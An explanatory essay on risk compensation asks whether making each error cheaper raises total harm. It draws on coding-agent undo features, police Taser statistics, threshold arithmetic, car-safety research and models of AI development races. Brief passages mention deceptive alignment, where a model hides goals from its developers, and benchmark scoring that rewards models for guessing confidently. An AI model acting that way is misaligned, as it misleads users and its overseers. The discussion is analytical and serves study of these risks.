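# Does lowering the cost of each AI error increase total harm through more frequent use?

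## What the question means and why police weapons bear on it

Designers of AI systems can limit the damage from a system's mistakes by keeping each one small or easy to undo. But people and the system itself may then check less and act sooner, and so make more mistakes. Whether total damage rises or falls depends on whether the increase in the number of mistakes outweighs the reduction in damage from each one.

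Coding agents are one example. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. Cline is an agent that works inside a programmer's editor. Every time it changes a file or runs a command, the software saves a snapshot of the project's files, and the programmer can return the project to any earlier snapshot. *Checkpoints*, Cline's documentation page for this feature, says that users can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing every change, since "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." It describes turning on automatic approval for edits and commands, letting the agent finish, looking at the final result, and rolling back if something is wrong.

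That advice is sensible for changes that the snapshots can undo. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar rewind function, but Anthropic warns users that the function does not restore files that the agent changed through shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). It also does not undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code can start for part of a task. And restoring a project's files cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent. A programmer who stops checking because everything seems reversible may be relying on a function that can undo only some of what the agent does.

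An impact limit is any design that restricts how much an AI system's action can change the world, or makes the change reversible. Snapshots are one example, and confining an agent to an isolated copy of a computer is another. Researchers have also proposed mathematical penalties that would steer an agent toward actions with few side effects.

### Errors, thresholds and total harm

Error cost means the harm that one mistaken action does, after any reversal or repair. Total harm follows by multiplication:

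total harm = number of errors × average error cost

If a safeguard halves the average harm per error, total harm rises only if errors more than double. If it cuts the average to a tenth, errors must increase more than tenfold before total harm rises. So when the reduction is large and real, people can become much more careless before total harm increases.

The number of errors depends in turn on how many actions someone takes and what share of them are wrong. Both can change with the action threshold, which is how sure a decision-maker must be that an action is right before taking it. A lower threshold allows more actions, and a larger share of the extra ones will usually be wrong because the decision-maker was less sure of them. The threshold changes with the perceived cost, which is what the decision-maker believes an error costs or the part of that cost they personally bear. The perceived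 cost may be well below the true cost. The programmer above may believe that every change is reversible when some are not, and a programmer working on someone else's system may know the true cost but bear little of it.

Drug policy researchers have used the same arithmetic for decades. Reuter and Caulkins (1995), in *Redefining the goals of national drug policy*, treated the total harm from drugs as the product of use and harm per use. They warned of the reverse of the problem here, that a programme that reduces use can raise the harm of each use so much that total harm goes up. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, split use into the number of users and the quantity each consumes, multiplied these by the harm per use, and added up the results across types of harm. They also noted the worry that efforts to make drug use safer will encourage more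 of it, which parallels the case of the programmer who stops checking. Their formula counts harm from every dose, whereas total harm as defined here comes only from errors, and many of an agent's edits and a police officer's uses of force are the right thing to do.

Decision-makers can use a new, milder option where they would otherwise have done something harsher (displacement), or where they would otherwise have done nothing or something milder still (added use). Displacement tends to lower harm and added use tends to raise it, and a single new tool can easily produce both.

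*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) presents a simple model of an officer trying to make an arrest. The officer can talk, use a low level of force such as a physical hold, or use a high level such as a gun. Each choice has drawbacks for the officer: the time it takes, the risk of getting hurt, the chance of discipline, and the suspect's likely injuries, to the extent the officer cares about them. The more the suspect resists, the more force the officer chooses. A Taser adds an option between the hold and the gun. Against a fairly dangerous suspect, the officer may prefer it to shooting because it is likely to harm the suspect less and less likely to lead to an accusation of excessive force. The officer may also prefer it to a physical struggle, which risks injury to the officer, or to talking, which is slow. Researchers on policing call a habit of reaching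 for the device in minor encounters "lazy cop syndrome".

A shock used in place of a gun is displacement, and one used in place of talk is added use. A shock used in place of a physical hold is harder to classify, because a struggle on the ground may injure a suspect more or less than a five-second shock does. The model counts the suspect's injuries only to the extent that the officer cares about them, which creates the gap between perceived cost and true cost.

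### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue about milder weapons or undo buttons often don't distinguish between the claims that use rises, that total harm rises, and that people are worse off overall.

Whether use rises depends on what we count. Taser use is bound to rise when a police department buys its first Tasers, so the informative number is total uses of force. That total would not change if every Taser use replaced one baton blow or gunshot.

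A rise in use does not establish a rise in total harm, because the average harm may have fallen by more. It is at least as easy to mistake a lower average for a lower total. Suppose ten serious errors each do 100 units of harm, and a new tool adds ninety trivial errors that do 1 unit each. The average harm per error drops from 100 to about 11, but total harm rises from 1,000 to 1,090 and the serious errors are as harmful as before. Ba and Grogger similarly distinguish injuries per incident from total injuries in police work, and point out that most earlier research took the single incident as its unit. Such studies cannot detect harm caused by an increase in the number of incidents.

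To show that people are worse off overall, one must also count the benefits and the harm that comes from holding back. A programmer who makes twice as many reversible mistakes but finishes in half the time may be happy with that trade-off. An officer who waits too long may let someone get stabbed. It also matters who benefits and who is harmed. A weapon could spare officers many injuries while leaving suspects no safer, or worse off, and a combined total would hide that difference.

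Police records fit this scheme imperfectly because an officer's report gives the force used and any injuries, but no independent judgement of whether the force was a mistake. A justified shock that leads to a broken wrist is recorded as an injury, while an unjustified shock that causes only pain may not be. Injuries and deaths are therefore only a rough measure of total harm.

### The weapons

A less-lethal weapon is one meant to subdue a person with a low risk of death. The Taser, made by the American company Axon, is the most common brand of conducted energy device. According to the College of Policing's *Conducted energy devices (Taser)*, the official guidance for British officers, pulling the trigger of most models ejects a pair of probes that trail insulated wires. When both probes reach the person's body or clothing, a current flows for five seconds, contracting the muscles and causing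 intense pain. The person may stiffen, curl up or fall, and may be unable to answer or obey until the current stops. They can recover immediately afterward, so officers have to take hold of them quickly or extend or repeat the shock. Much of the danger comes from the fall, because a person who cannot control their posture may hit their head on the ground or a wall.

The probes also have to land far enough apart. SACMILL, the scientific committee that reviewed the newest model for the British government, says consistent incapacitation requires a spread of 23 to 30 centimetres or more. At very short range, the probes of older models may not separate that far.

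An officer can use most Tasers in two other ways. In direct contact mode, which American writers call drive-stun, the officer presses the device against the person's body and pulls the trigger without firing probes. This causes local pain but does not disable the muscles. The officer can also threaten the person without shocking them, by drawing the device, aiming it, placing its red laser dot on their chest, or making it spark visibly, which is called "arcing". The College of Policing notes that the vast majority of British uses involve no shock.

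Taser models differ enough to affect comparisons between years. The Taser 10 fires up to ten probes one at a time and has a maximum range of 13.7 metres, compared with 7.6 metres for the two previous models. It cannot arc or shock by contact. Instead of a spark, it uses a strobing light and a synthesised sound as a warning, and SACMILL considers their deterrent value unknown.

Pepper spray and baton rounds are weapons of the same kind. Pepper spray is an irritant that makes the eyes burn and breathing difficult. American police agencies widely adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s, before the Taser. A baton round, often called a plastic bullet, is a blunt projectile that hurts on impact but is designed not to penetrate. The current British version has a soft nose and is fired from a single-shot launcher that only specially trained officers may use.

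### What police forces count as a use

Police statistics usually define Taser use much more broadly than ordinary speech, where it means firing the device. The Home Office's *User guide to Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* counts drawing a Taser as a use if a person could reasonably perceive it as force. It also counts drawing a baton or irritant spray, but not wearing a Taser in its holster.

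Each report covers one officer's use of force against one person. If three officers pin a man to the ground and one of them also handcuffs him, that makes three reports, one of which lists two tactics. Each tactic counts once per report, however often the officer repeated it. The Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* gives 812,449 reports containing 1,145,474 tactics for the year to March 2025. Neither figure is the number of people police used force against.

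The published Taser figures count each officer's use only under the highest category reached. An officer who draws, aims, places the red dot and then fires appears once, under "fired". The count of firings is therefore fairly reliable, but it doesn't show how many shocks the person received. Forces did not record whether an officer discharged the device once, several times, or for longer than the standard five seconds until the year to March 2024. Counting reports can reveal Taser use in too many cases but not too many shocks in a single case, and the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, describes both as overuse.

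The figures have other weaknesses. When a report lists several tactics and an injury, it doesn't show which tactic caused the injury. The statistics exclude force used at designated public order events. Forces moved Taser reporting to a new system in April 2017, and the Home Office warns that figures from before and after that date are not fully comparable. It also attributes part of the recent growth in recorded tactics to better recording.

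The United States has no mandatory national system, so American research relies mostly on individual departments' forms. As Ba and Grogger describe Chicago's rules, officers must file a Tactical Response Report after using force on anyone who actively resists or attacks, unless the person only ran away and the officer subdued them without injury, using only commands and a control hold. If the person is cooperative or passively resisting, officers generally need to file only if the person is injured or alleges an injury. If an officer who would once have chased and handcuffed a fleeing person under that exception now fires a Taser instead, the officer must file a report that would not have been required before. Recorded force rises by one, although the officer would have used force either way.

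Some of what looks like added use may therefore be force that previously went unrecorded. The records also have a larger gap, because an officer who talks someone into giving up without touching them files no report under either country's rules. Added use can replace these encounters, and it shows up only indirectly, as growth in the total number of reports.

### Why this record is informative

Despite these faults, police forces have run something close to the experiment the question calls for. They added a milder tool and took nothing away. American officers kept their guns, batons and sprays when the Taser arrived, and each officer largely decided when to use it, within the limits of policy. In Chicago, for instance, the rules permit a Taser against people who actively resist or attack, but not against those who comply or resist only passively.

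The dates when police adopted Tasers are known and differ from place to place. British home secretaries authorised successive models in 2003, 2005, 2017 and 2020. According to the National Institute of Justice, Seattle's police began using Tasers in December 2000 and Orlando's in February 2003, while Austin's phased them in from 2003 to June 2004. By 2011 more than 11,000 American agencies had such devices. A researcher can compare the same department before and after adoption and, because the dates differ, check whether a change happens when each city adopts the weapon or everywhere at the same time.

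Chicago allows a sharper comparison because its police department gave Tasers to different ranks at different times. It bought its first Tasers in 2004 but gave them only to sergeants and field training officers. In March 2010 it issued roughly 400 to patrol officers, aiming to put one in every patrol car. Because sergeants had Tasers throughout, Ba and Grogger use changes in sergeants' use of force to estimate how patrol officers' use of force would have changed anyway, through shifts in crime, for example. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups' use of force would otherwise have changed in parallel.

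Applying evidence about police officers to AI agents is a large leap. A shock is milder than a bullet but can't be undone, whereas the programmer's snapshot reduces harm by letting the programmer undo an error. An officer may have to decide within seconds, while afraid, and may have to answer for the decision in court. A coding agent also involves two thresholds, the user's for approving an action and the model's for attempting it, and police data bear more directly on the user's.

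## When cheaper errors add up to more harm: a model with numbers

A person or program deciding whether to act rarely knows for certain that the action is right. Let p be the probability that it is. Suppose that a right action gains b and a wrong one costs c, both compared with doing nothing. Acting then brings pb − (1 − p)c on average, which is more than zero when

p > c / (b + c)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If a wrong action loses nine times what a right one gains, the decision-maker should be more than 90% sure before acting. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold is 50%, and if the loss is a tenth of the gain, it is about 9%. So when errors lead to smaller losses, even a perfectly careful decision-maker should act on weaker evidence.

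Medical researchers have used this formula since the 1970s, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer applied it to patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested it on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, with written cases of a possible blood clot in the lungs. Every patient had a 50% chance of having the clot, but the ratio of treatment's benefit to its harm varied. At the lowest ratio 39% of participants would treat, at the middle ratio 98%, and at the highest all of them. Participants were more willing to treat as the ratio rose, as the formula predicts, but 25 of the 41 declined at the lowest ratio, where the formula still favoured treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that a low threshold can be rational and still produce a great deal of over-treatment. When nearly every doctor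 treats patients who have a 50% chance of a clot, about half the patients they treat don't have one.

The same threshold can apply to software. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), describes LookOut, an assistant that Microsoft Research built for the email program Outlook. LookOut estimated the probability that someone reading a message wanted to schedule a meeting, and opened the calendar unprompted only if that probability was high enough. The threshold is lower on a larger screen, where an unwanted calendar window is less of a nuisance. LookOut could also ask the user first, which is the best choice at intermediate probabilities. As mistaken actions become less disruptive, the threshold for acting without asking falls, so the program acts in some cases where it would previously have asked.

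A lower threshold lets through more errors. For small changes, total harm rises only if the number of errors grows by more than 1% for each 1% fall in the harm each one does. Economists call the ratio of these two percentages an elasticity. Whether it is above 1 depends on how many cases lie just below the old threshold, which the threshold formula doesn't specify.

### A thousand cases

This example has 1,000 cases, with the probability of being right spread evenly from 0 to 1, and b = 1. The figures illustrate how the quantities change together and are not estimates for any real weapon or software.

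At c = 9 the threshold is 90%, so the decision-maker acts in the 100 cases above it. Those actions are right 95% of the time on average, which leaves 5 errors. Each costs 9, so total harm is 45, and subtracting that from the 95 gains leaves a net benefit of 50. The same steps give the results for cheaper errors:

| Error cost (c) | Action threshold | Actions | Errors | Total harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
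| 9 | 90% | 100 | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 909 | 413 | 41 | 455 |

Cutting the harm per error from 9 to 1 nearly triples total harm, because there are 25 times as many errors. Cutting the harm per error further, to 0.1, brings total harm slightly below its starting level.

In general, the number of errors is 500/(1 + c)² and total harm is 500c/(1 + c)². Total harm peaks at c = 1, where an error costs as much as a right action gains. It is the same at any cost and its reciprocal, such as 9 and 1/9, so starting from c = 9, the cost must fall more than 81-fold before total harm drops below its old level. Starting from c = 2, the cost must fall more than fourfold, and from c = 1 or below, any reduction lowers total harm. By this measure, a safeguard is most likely to backfire when it makes very costly errors moderately costly.

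Net benefit, however, keeps rising as c falls. At c = 9, the decision-maker avoids nearly all errors by passing up 900 cases, but acting would have been right in 405 of them. At c = 0.1, only about 4 such opportunities are lost. Net benefit would also rise if the probabilities weren't evenly spread. When each error does less harm, the decision-maker is better off even at the old threshold, so someone who bears all the harm and judges the probabilities correctly will lower the threshold only if that improves things further. If total harm then rises, the benefits rise by more, although the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

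### How much depends on the even spread

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) models police officers as searching a stopped driver when the chance of finding contraband exceeds a threshold. In a hypothetical example, drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband. An officer with a threshold anywhere from 2% to 70% searches only the likelier group. If needless searches become less harmful and the threshold falls within that range, their number stays the same, so total harm falls in proportion to the harm of each search. But once the threshold drops below 1%, the officer searches everyone. If 100 of 1,000 drivers belong to the likelier group, needless searches rise from 25 to 916.

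Smoother spreads can also reverse the result. The table below compares total harm for the even spread with two lopsided ones. In one, most actions would be wrong and the average probability of being right is 10%. In the other, most would be right and the average is 90%. (The number of cases at each probability is proportional to (1 − p)⁸ and p⁸ respectively.)

| Spread of 1,000 cases | Total harm at c = 9 | At c = 1 | At c = 0.1 |
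|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | almost 0 | 0.9 | 35 |
| Even | 45 | 125 | 41 |
| Mostly right | 238 | 99 | 10 |

When most possible actions would be wrong, the decision-maker takes almost none of them at a high error cost and many more at a low one. Going from c = 1 to c = 0.1 then multiplies total harm by about 40, whereas with the even spread it cuts harm by two-thirds. When most actions would be right, the decision-maker was already taking many of them, so lowering the error cost adds few errors, and every cut in the table lowers total harm. A new tool's effect on total harm therefore depends heavily on whether it reaches a large pool of doubtful cases that people used to leave alone.

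He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a language model to answer a question or decline, depending on a confidence target stated in the prompt. By the threshold formula, a 90% target corresponds to a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, and a 10% target to a penalty of about 0.11, an 81-fold difference. With the even spread, the model would make 81 times as many errors at the 10% target, so total harm would be the same at both. On eight sets of test questions, the model declined about 49% of the time at the 90% target and 19% at the 10% target, and its answers were right about 81% and 68% of the time. Errors therefore rose from roughly 97 to 260 per 1,000 questions, less than threefold. Multiplied by the penalties, total harm falls from about 870 to about 29.

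The lenient target changed the model's decision on only about 30% of the questions, compared with 80% of the cases in the even spread. The model answered half of the questions even at the strict target and declined a fifth even at the lenient one. It may not follow its target exactly, so the small change in errors doesn't prove that doubtful questions were scarce. But for this model and these questions, the drop in harm per error easily outweighed the increase in errors.

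The formula also assumes, for simplicity, that an error does the same harm whatever the probability of being right. *The threshold model revisited* (2018) extends the medical version to cases where this assumption fails. If the patients with the least certain diagnoses are also the frailest, lowering the threshold adds errors that do more harm than the earlier ones. Tests on clear-cut cases could then overstate how much a safeguard reduces the average harm per error once people rely on it in doubtful cases.

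### When perceived cost falls below true cost

Net benefit is only sure to rise if the decision-maker acts on the true cost. Suppose the true cost of an error is 3, again with the even spread. Someone who knows this sets a threshold of 75%, takes 250 actions and makes about 31 errors, for a total harm of 94 and a net benefit of 125. Someone who thinks the cost is 0.25 sets the threshold at 20%, takes 800 actions and makes 320 errors. The 480 right actions gain 480, but the errors do 960 in harm, for a net loss of 480.

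Small misperceptions do less damage. With a true cost of 3, net benefit stays positive as long as the perceived cost is above 1. At exactly 1 the gains and losses cancel, and below 1 people would be better off overall if the decision-maker never acted.

A real improvement can therefore lead to a worse outcome. If a safeguard cuts the true error cost from 9 to 3, but users come to believe it is only 0.25, total harm rises from 45 to 960 and a net benefit of 50 becomes a net loss of 480. If users judged the new cost correctly, total harm would still double, but net benefit would rise to 125. The mistaken belief causes the loss, and a programmer who assumes that every change can be rolled back risks making the same mistake.

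The perceived cost of an error can also be low because someone else bears the harm. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, studied 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011 and found that only 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon. An officer who followed the threshold formula with accurate probabilities could have a success rate that low only with a threshold of 1.7% or less, which means treating one weapon found as worth at least 58 fruitless frisks. That threshold may be right if missing a weapon is dangerous enough. The low success rate could also arise because the pedestrian, rather than the officer, bears the humiliation of a fruitless frisk, or because officers overestimate how often people are armed. The officers also did not apply the same threshold to everyone. They were about 15 percentage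 points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white pedestrians with the same estimated risk.

AI developers can create a similar gap through the way they score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A wrong answer then scores the same as declining to answer, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. Guessing is always the best way to score highly, however much a confident falsehood might harm a user. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions, set so that answering raises the expected score only above a chosen level of confidence.

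Stating a penalty for errors does not guarantee that a model will respond to it. In an earlier attempt to train a model on stated penalties, the error rate hardly changed with the target. He et al. traced this failure to the training algorithm, which generates several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much the rewards vary within the group. When a group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and refusals, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect on training as a penalty of 0.11. Dropping the division was one of the changes that made their own model responsive.

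### When the mild action replaces a harsh one

In the thousand cases, the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, so every extra action is added use. But a milder weapon may also replace a harsher one. Suppose a mistaken use of the milder weapon does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken use of the harsher one. A hundred mild errors then do as much harm as ten harsh ones. Total harm falls if more than ten of the hundred mild errors replaced harsh ones, and rises if fewer did.

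Total harm falls only if the share of mild actions that replace harsh ones is greater than the mild action's harm as a fraction of the harsh one's. If the mild action does 30% as much harm as the harsh one, more than 30% of its uses must replace the harsh one. This assumes that the other uses replace something harmless, such as talking. If they replace something half as harmful as the mild action, they add less harm, so the required share is lower. For a mild action that does 10% as much harm as the harsh one, the share drops from one use in 10 to about one in 19.

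Tobacco researchers use the same arithmetic to argue about safer nicotine products. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* includes a graph showing that a product 90% less dangerous than cigarettes needs ten times as many users to do equal harm. Phillips (2009), who favours such products, calculates in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers than switching* how many new users would cancel out the benefit of one smoker switching. If the product carries a tenth of the risk of smoking, the answer is nine. Phillips estimates the relative risk at 1%, which raises the answer to 99, and argues that no realistic growth in use could then increase total harm. The conclusion is persuasive if the estimate is right, so much of the dispute over any milder option depends on how much less harmful it is.

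With weapons, a mild action can also replace only as many harsh ones as would have happened without it. If a mild error does a tenth of the harm of a harsh one, and a new weapon replaces all ten harsh errors a police force would have made in a year, total harm still rises once officers make more than a hundred mild errors. The rarer the harsh action was, the less added use it can take to cancel out the benefit of replacing it.

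Ba and Grogger's model of the arresting officer allows for both displacement and added use. Their officer chooses among several options, whereas the threshold formula compares a single action with doing nothing. Talking takes longer than a shock, and they count the extra time against talking. Here, the time saved would be part of b, the benefit of the shock. Their model has no explicit probability that force is a mistake, so it can't be used to calculate the number of errors.

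In both models, ignoring part of the harm lowers the officer's threshold for using force. In the example with a true cost of 3, an officer who counted only a twelfth of it would perceive a cost of 0.25 and produce the net loss of 480. Training or discipline that makes the officer count more of the harm raises the threshold again. Neither model alone predicts whether total force will rise or fall when officers receive Tasers. In Chicago, it rose at first, then fell after retraining.

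## Three answers and what divides them

As the arithmetic in the last section shows, total harm can rise or fall. People who disagree about milder weapons or safer software mostly disagree about the quantities involved. Some expect people to overuse a mild tool until it does more harm than it prevents. Others expect it to replace worse things, and think any extra carelessness will be too small to cancel the benefit. Still others think the result depends on who decides when to use the tool and what consequences that person faces for a mistake.

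### A British dispute over Tasers

In August 2026 the crime and justice working group of Britain's Green Party drafted a conference motion to withdraw "lethal tools and tactics" from the police, giving Tasers and pepper spray as examples. David Matthews reports in UnHerd (2026) that the Conservative shadow home secretary, Chris Philp, called the idea "madness". The Greens' leader, Zack Polanski, responded that the motion was one of more than 150 draft submissions and might never reach a debate. Labour politicians objected too. Shipton (2026) reports in *Welsh Labour Police Commissioner attacks Greens over proposal to stop police using Tasers* that Andy Dunbobbin, the elected commissioner who oversees the North Wales force, attacked the motion on social media.

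Matthews argues that removing Tasers would bring back strikes, punches and kicks. Before British police had Tasers, an officer without a gun could use spray or a truncheon, or struggle with the suspect. The motion would have removed spray too, leaving only the last two options. West Midlands Police Federation's *Chair condemns proposal to strip officers of Taser* (2026) quotes Jess Davies, who chairs the local branch of the officers' staff association. Davies says that 86 officers are assaulted every day and that often "just drawing these items can help de-escalate a situation".

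The campaign group StopWatch defended the Greens for raising the question. Its newsletter *August 2026* (StopWatch UK, 2026) cites a United Nations principle that officers should try non-violent means first as far as possible. It describes the responsibility an officer feels as a form of internal accountability. A weapon that officers regard as safe could reduce that feeling. StopWatch also complains that no assessment of the Taser 10's effect on children's rights was public when the Home Office approved the weapon, although SACMILL, the government's scientific committee, had recommended one. It says the sidestepping of such standards was a key reason it left the police chiefs' advisory group on Tasers in 2020.

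Both sides can use the same statistics. Matthews cites Home Office figures in which recorded Taser incidents roughly doubled, from about 17,000 in 2017-18 to more than 33,000 in 2023-24, although in most of them the officer only drew or aimed the weapon. Matthews suggests that the Taser may be acting as a deterrent. A critic could say that officers now threaten people with a painful weapon in encounters they used to settle by talking. Neither reading can be confirmed from the totals, because they don't show what each officer would have done without a Taser.

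### The case that cheaper errors invite overuse

Geoffrey Alpert, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, led the study that raised the worry about "lazy cop syndrome". According to the National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, comments from officers and trainers hinted that some officers might be relying on a Taser instead of their skill at resolving conflict, or even instead of physical holds. Some suspects also told the researchers that officers had used Tasers early on, though suspects have reasons to say so. The team presented over-reliance as a question for further research.

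The worry is plausible because a mild tool attracts less scrutiny than a harsh one. A police shooting leads to an investigation, whereas an unnecessary threat with a Taser may require only a form. Each extra use looks minor to the officer and the supervisor, so neither has much reason to notice that Taser use is growing.

In the 1970s and 1980s the sociologist Stanley Cohen made a similar argument about punishment. Reformers had introduced community supervision and schemes that steered offenders away from the courts as milder substitutes for prison. Cohen argued that the authorities often applied them to people they would previously have warned or left alone, while the prisons stayed full. Criminologists call this net-widening. The milder sanctions are used in addition to prison and displace little of it. They can also lead to harsh outcomes, because someone who breaks the conditions of a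 mild sanction may end up in prison for an offence that would once have earned a warning.

The best-known version of the argument concerns cars. From the 1960s, American regulators required manufacturers to fit seat belts and other protective equipment. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, accepts that the rules made accidents less harmful but argues that drivers responded by taking more risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises the work's best-known conclusion, that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. If so, regulation left total deaths about the same but shifted some of them from drivers and passengers to pedestrians and others, who had no say in how fast anyone drove.

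Racing drivers may compensate even more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers' response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would kill. That result is directly relevant to error cost because it separates the effect of making crashes less deadly from the effect of making them less likely.

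Some AI researchers expect the same behaviour from people who use or build AI. *Unsafe at any AUC (2026)*, which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, warns that safety features such as seat belts can lead operators to take more risks, until they are back at the level of risk they tolerate. *Representation Engineering (2023)*, which presents ways to read and steer what happens inside a model, concedes that this work could make people less worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Companies or countries might then race harder to develop AI.

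Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe turned this concern into a mathematical model, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains. Suppose researchers discover how to make AI systems safer and every company learns the method. A company can keep its system's performance the same at lower risk, or it can get ahead of its rivals by building a more capable system that would previously have been too dangerous. If enough companies do the second, competition can make the systems they deploy as risky as before. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study rival states in a similar position. They conclude that when the states are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, efforts to make those technologies safer "will be attenuated or reversed by risk compensation".

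A developer with no rivals could behave in the same way. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a developer choosing how capable a system to deploy. Call the capability x and the amount of safety work s. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−x/s), where e is about 2.718, so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer values a catastrophe at 0, a world without the system at k, and a world with a safe system at x + k. The expected value of deploying is therefore

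e^(−x/s) × (x + k)

A little more capability raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(x + k) and lowers the first by a proportion of 1/s. The developer does best where the two are equal, at x = s − k, or at no capability at all if s is below k. These are the results when k = 1:

| Safety work (s) | Capability chosen (x) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Expected value to developer |
|---|---|---|---|
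| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.1 |
| 40 | 39 | 38% | 15.1 |

Every increase in safety work makes the developer better off and a catastrophe more likely. By the developer's own valuation, the extra capability is worth the extra danger, but people who would die in the catastrophe and gain little from the system would disagree. The result also depends on k. If the developer thought a world without AI was no better than a catastrophe, so that k = 0, the chance of avoiding one would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. If k were negative, more safety work would make a catastrophe less likely.

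The post gives aeroplanes as a real example of safety improvements leading to more crash deaths, because they led more people to fly. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

### The case that cheaper errors reduce harm

Aeroplanes also support the opposite case. Once they were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight. Pilots didn't respond by flying recklessly, because that might save passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

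The results in the table above change if there is a limit on what people can gain from recklessness. Suppose that capability cannot usefully go beyond 3. The chance of avoiding catastrophe still falls to 47% as safety work rises to 4. After that, the developer gains nothing from extra capability, so more safety work reduces the danger. The chance rises to 74% when safety work reaches 10 and to 93% when it reaches 40. Whether a safeguard increases or reduces danger therefore depends on how much safety work its users are already doing.

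*Notes on risk compensation* uses this to explain why racing drivers seem to offset safety measures more than ordinary motorists do. Racing drivers have more to gain from driving slightly faster, since it can win them a race but gets a commuter home only a few minutes earlier.

Research on ordinary cars has mostly moved away from Peltzman's conclusion that drivers cancel the whole benefit of safety devices. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in time-series data, but the direct effect of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared seat-belt use and deaths across American states. They concluded that wearing belts reduced total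 traffic deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers careless.

According to the Angry Bear blog post *Peltzman Effect*, Cohen and Einav even suggest that seat belts might make drivers more careful, because fastening one may remind them that the road is dangerous. If so, a safeguard that requires a small deliberate act could encourage caution in a way that one working unseen in the background, such as a coding agent's automatic snapshots, could not.

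The evidence is mixed. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), reviewing earlier tests of car safety policies, note that most found some offsetting but used aggregate data, such as national totals, which can't show whether the people with safer cars were the ones who drove worse. Studies that find no offsetting may have looked too soon, because, as *Notes on risk compensation* points out, drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits. The post also repeats a thought experiment in which lawmakers ban seat belts and every steering wheel has a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. People would surely drive more carefully, so some compensation must exist, but it could be far too small to raise total harm.

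For police weapons, the argument depends more on what the weapon replaces than on how officers' attitudes change. Officers will still have to deal with some violent or suicidal people if a department takes away a mild option. Alpert's team, which raised the worry about lazy officers, still recommended that departments allow Tasers and pepper spray when a suspect resists at least defensively. The National Institute of Justice explains that both weapons can prevent or shorten the physical struggles in which officers and suspects get hurt. Alpert's team thought police managers could control overuse through policy, training and monitoring.

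Police also argue that drawing a Taser without firing it can prevent harm. If the sight of the weapon persuades someone to drop a knife, the officer records a use of force, but nobody has received a shock and a fight may never start. Such uses could therefore rise while harm falls. It is harder to establish how many of them prevent a fight and how many only frighten someone who would have complied anyway, partly because an officer who draws a Taser and gets compliance will naturally credit the Taser.

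Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app for the model by Trager and colleagues, doubts the model's most alarming result, that a safety improvement can raise total risk above its original level. It says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, although competition can make the problem worse for AI. In the model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular mathematical formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and the outcome "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

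Their model also has a performance boundary that companies cannot practically exceed. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so they can't turn a safety improvement into more performance, and the improvement simply reduces risk. Companies that are holding back can respond by taking more risk, so only large improvements are sure to help. Small improvements therefore reduce risk most reliably at the least careful companies. One reader made this point in reply to *Notes on risk compensation* and doubted that AI developers were then holding back much for safety. The reader added that much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are. Such research could make a developer more cautious, even if it also makes systems safer.

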